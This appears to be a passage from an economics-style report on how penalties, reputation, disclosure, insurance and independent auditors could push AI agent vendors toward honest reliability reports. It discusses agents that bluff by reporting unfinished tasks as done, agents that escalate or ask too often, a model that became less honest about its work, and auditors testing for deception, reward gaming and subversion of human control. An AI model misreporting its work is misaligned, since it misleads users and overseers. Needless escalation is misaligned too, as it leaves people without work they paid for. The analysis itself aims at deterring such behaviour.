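The agent in the earlier worked example charges $10 and succeeds on 40% of hard tasks. If the user pays for every attempt, a bluff on a hard task earns the vendor $10. If the user pays only for success, the bluff still earns 0.4 × $10 = $4 on average, while an honest report of low confidence earns nothing. A money-back guarantee gives the same result, because a refund costs the vendor only the fee.

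To make the bluff unprofitable in a single transaction, each failure must cost the vendor a further amount F. The agent fails 60% of the time, so bluffing loses money when

0.6 × F > 0.4 × $10, that is, when F > $6.67.

Honest reporting pays when the penalty F is greater than f × p/(1 − p), where f is the fee and p is the chance of success. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of the same form for benchmarks.

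| Agent's chance of success | Penalty above which the vendor should decline the task |
|---|---|
| 20% | $2.50 |
| 40% | $6.67 |
| 50% | $10 |
| 60% | $15 |
| 90% | $90 |

A penalty can be too large. In the example, a success is worth $100 and a user who works alone gains $60, so the user and the vendor together gain from delegation only when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. A $15 penalty puts the vendor's break-even point at exactly 60%. A penalty above $90 would make even the easy tasks unprofitable, and the vendor would do best to sell an agent that escalates everything.

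The penalty must be larger when users miss some failures, because the vendor collects its fee for those failures and pays nothing. The penalty needed to deter a bluff on a hard task is $6.67 if the user notices every failure, $23.33 if the user notices half, and $73.33 if the user notices a fifth.

### Reputation depends on who sees the error

The risk of losing a customer can replace a penalty if customers notice errors and can leave. Suppose a customer notices every failure, and one noticed failure in 50 makes them leave. To deter a bluff, their future business must then be worth more than 50 × $6.67, or about $333. An honest agent that charges only for success earns $5.40 for each task the customer brings, so the customer must have about 62 more tasks to bring. If the customer notices only half of the failures, that number rises to 216.

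A company that gives an agent thousands of programming tasks easily meets this condition, but a traveler who asks an airline's chatbot one question doesn't. In customer service, the person who receives the wrong answer also can't cancel the contract with the vendor, and the manager who can may never hear about the error. Even a manager who does hear about it may keep the agent because the company has built its procedures around it.

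Businesses do seem to notice failures. In an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 61% of respondents whose organizations test AI before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then failed customers at least once in the past year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

The surveys also asked whether companies let agents change live systems based only on automated tests, without human review. Among respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

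A 19-point drop in a month is surprisingly fast for a change in company policy, and part of it may come from differences in who answered. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members. More of the August respondents had the final say on AI purchases, but the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. The 56% figure comes from about 118 people, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about nine points. Plumb adds that the data don't establish why respondents became more cautious.

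Such surveys record only what buyers say about their policies and plans, so they can't show that a company canceled a contract because an agent overstated its reliability, or that a more honest vendor won the business. The question about live systems was also about trust in automated tests, not trust in an agent's own reports.

Honest vendors benefit from their reputation only when buyers can tell which vendors overstated their agents' reliability. If buyers lose trust in agents generally, honest vendors lose sales too.

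### Accuracy scores steer buyers, up to a point

In what economists call a "market for lemons", buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, so they will pay only for average quality. Sellers of good products, which cost more to make, may then leave the market, which lowers the average quality.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) tested how people buy in such a market. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Each correct decision earned 30 coins.

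Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's accuracy score. A third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. These lemons represented products that do well on a benchmark but fail in ordinary use because their developers trained them on poor data.

The table shows the success rates that follow from this design and the measured effect of showing the scores. Erlei and colleagues assumed that participants working alone would be right about 55% of the time.

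| Lemons among the ten systems | Success rate, system picked at random | Success rate, picked from those with high scores | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8.0 |

With three or six lemons, the scores led to roughly one more correct decision in ten. With nine lemons, three of the four high-scoring systems were lemons, and the gain was small and could be due to chance.

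Another 30 participants faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system. They earned 91.4 more coins per ten decisions than participants who saw only names. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could always choose a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. A vendor that proves its agent is reliable may therefore still not win much of the work.

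Showing the scores led participants to choose better systems but not to delegate more often, so good systems gained business at the expense of bad ones. Honest vendors need this kind of reward, but the sellers in the experiment were simulated and the price was fixed, so the results can't show that a real vendor would earn more by disclosing its failures.

The scores also helped the lemons that scored high. With six lemons in the pool, following the scores instead of picking at random raised a buyer's chance of choosing any particular high-scoring lemon from one in ten to one in six. A vendor that advertises a programming benchmark to sell a customer-service agent could benefit in the same way.

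Experience was a poor substitute for disclosure. Participants learned after every decision whether it was correct, but they met a new pool of systems each time, so they could learn only how common lemons were. Without scores, they overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates hardly improved over the 30 rounds.

### Will vendors disclose voluntarily?

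If disclosure cost nothing and buyers could verify it, every vendor except the worst should, in theory, publish its failure rate. Once the best vendor publishes, buyers think less of the vendors that haven't, so the second-best gains by publishing too, and so on down to the worst. In practice, as Erlei and colleagues describe, sellers often reveal only favorable facts, delay bad news or make their products hard to compare.

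Mandatory disclosure has worked in some other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve and customers to favor the better ones. But they also cite evidence that public report cards in healthcare encouraged providers to select patients by risk. A vendor that had to publish its success rate could similarly have its agent turn down difficult tasks that it would probably have completed.

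A more useful disclosure for agents would give both the share of tasks reported as done that were actually done and the share of all tasks that the agent handed back. Falsely claiming to have finished hard tasks would lower the first figure, and handing back tasks the agent could have done would raise the second. A buyer would still need to know that the vendor had measured both on ordinary work.

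### Few contracts impose a penalty

A contract can make the vendor pay for failures, but under most of the terms described earlier the vendor loses only its fee. Fin's vendor, for example, deducts its charge if a customer returns to the same conversation. Performance warranties are uncommon and vendors usually disclaim liability, so the only other thing they usually lose is business.

The liability caps in most AI contracts are less of an obstacle to penalties for failure than they seem. Suppose a user brings 100 tasks to the agent in the worked example, pays $10 per success and receives $15 per failure. An honest vendor would collect $540 in fees and pay $90 in penalties. A vendor whose agent always bluffs would collect $700 and pay $450. Even a cap equal to the fees would not reduce either penalty, so the honest vendor would still earn $200 more.

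The harder problem is deciding what counts as a failure. If the vendor decides, it can reduce its penalties by counting some failures as successes. If the buyer decides, it can dispute good work to collect money, and it has less reason to give the agent clear instructions. Intercom cited a similar risk when it defended its rule on employees who step in.

A neutral reviewer would not need to check every task. If the reviewer checks one task in ten at random, the contract can set a penalty of $150 for each failure found, which costs the vendor an average of $15 per failure. However, a small vendor could lose a lot of money if the sample happens to include an unusually large share of its failures.

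Penalties also favor accurate estimates over modest ones. In MarketBench's simulated market, GPT-5.2 lost most of the jobs because its estimates were too modest. A vendor facing real penalties would have a similar reason to correct an agent that asks too often.

### Insurance can strengthen or remove the penalty

A vendor that owes penalties may want to insure against them. With a $15 penalty, the honest agent in the example would cost its insurer $0.90 for each task a user brings, and the agent that always bluffs would cost $4.50. An insurer that covered equal numbers of each and couldn't tell them apart would have to charge at least $2.70 per task.

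The honest vendor would then pay three times its expected losses, while the bluffing vendor would pay only 60% of its own. Honest vendors would have good reason to drop the insurance, leaving the insurer with the riskiest vendors. This is the lemons problem again, with the insurer as the uninformed party.

A flat premium would also stop the penalty from deterring bluffs. Once the vendor has paid the premium, a failure costs it nothing extra, so a bluff on a hard task is again worth $4. The vendor regains an incentive to report honestly only if the premium depends on the agent's record. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to measure overconfidence accurately, which makes them promising customers for the kind of audit described in the previous section.

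### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Disclosure, penalties and insurance all depend on an honest count of failures. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a firm no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could remove auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants often paid less for a report than it would have cost to take the readings, which suggests that auditors didn't take some of them.

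The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They had an independent agency repeat a random sample of readings without warning. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%.
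- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy, as measured by the repeated readings.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The changes cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants then polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

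The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. Repeating a pollution reading a few weeks later is fairly simple, but a vendor may have replaced its AI agent before anyone can retest it.

A version for AI agents could have vendors pay into a common fund that assigns auditors at random. A second team would check a fifth of each auditor's scores, and auditors would earn more the more closely their scores matched the second team's. As in Gujarat, the results would also need consequences, such as a contract penalty or a higher insurance premium.

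### The outside auditors of 2026

Leading developers began letting in outside evaluators in late 2026. Six employees of METR now work inside Anthropic with company equipment and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

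METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, which work under different terms: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.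 Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Leading AI companies signed a set of commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the accord to hire external auditors by December 31, with standards for internal controls to follow in January. The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

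| Arrangement | What the auditors examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from its models and research | Anthropic decides what fits the redaction categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
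| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in a large training run, and the systems that monitor it | Access covers one selected run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | No published results on internal-only models |
| Auditors under the accord | "Model safety" | Nonbinding |

None of these arrangements explicitly covers calibration. Transluce's review comes closest, because an agent that falsely reports that it finished its work might fail a test for deception. But such a test could miss an agent that sincerely overestimates how well it did, and no published plan describes comparing an agent's confidence with its results on customers' tasks. The January standards could add that comparison.

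Auditors would also have to test the whole product. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, points out that testing only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reports. This applies to confidence too, because a product's instructions can make an agent sound surer than the model would on its own.

### Independence without a fee

In all of these arrangements, the developer chooses its own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but its need for the developer's consent is another. It hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment and will need OpenAI's consent again.

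Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the independence standard Transluce relies on can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation, and that its employment check overlooks pending job offers. These arguments are about incentives and don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. METR's disclosure of the redactions at Anthropic is some evidence that an evaluator can publish things a developer might prefer to leave out.

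Anthropic acknowledges that there is also "no settled system for funding independent evaluation." Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so evaluation is only part of its interest in the industry. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators, and a central pool like Gujarat's would fit that purpose.

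Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter requirements, but Gujarat's repeated readings suggest the question is a good one.

### Does honesty already sell?

Some vendors act as though honest reporting pays. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become less honest about its work. Both companies sell to programmers, who can often catch a false report by running the code.

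Honest reports are also worth money to a buyer who reviews an agent's work. The two agents described earlier each complete 70 of 100 tasks, but one warns of most of its failures and the other reports every task as done. A buyer who accepts unreviewed work when at most one task in ten is faulty could skip checking the 75 tasks the honest agent reports as done, which would save 12.5 hours, but would need to check all of the other agent's work. If the shift toward human review in VentureBeat's August survey is real, more buyers now have a reason to pay for honest reports.

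But a buyer has to measure the difference before paying for it, and until then competition favors the bluffing vendor. When users pay only for success and believe what the agent reports, the honest agent in the worked example earns $5.40 per task and one that always bluffs earns $7. The bluffing vendor could cut its price from $10 to $7.71 and still earn as much as the honest one. A buyer comparing the two would see a lower price and an agent that takes on every task. Radzevick and Moore saw the same pressure among human advisers competing for customers.

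Vendors therefore probably gain most from honest reporting when they sell to large buyers who test agents on their own work, and least where errors stay hidden, as in much of customer service. More buyers may be testing agents. The share of VentureBeat's respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, although the two samples differed. OpenAI also sells agents, so buyers using its tools should still choose the tasks themselves and check a sample of the results.

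A penalty would help even buyers who can't compare agents in advance, as long as somebody finds the failures afterward. With a $15 penalty per failure and the original $10 price, the honest vendor would earn $4.50 per task and the bluffing vendor $2.50, so the bluffing vendor couldn't charge less and still earn as much as the honest one.
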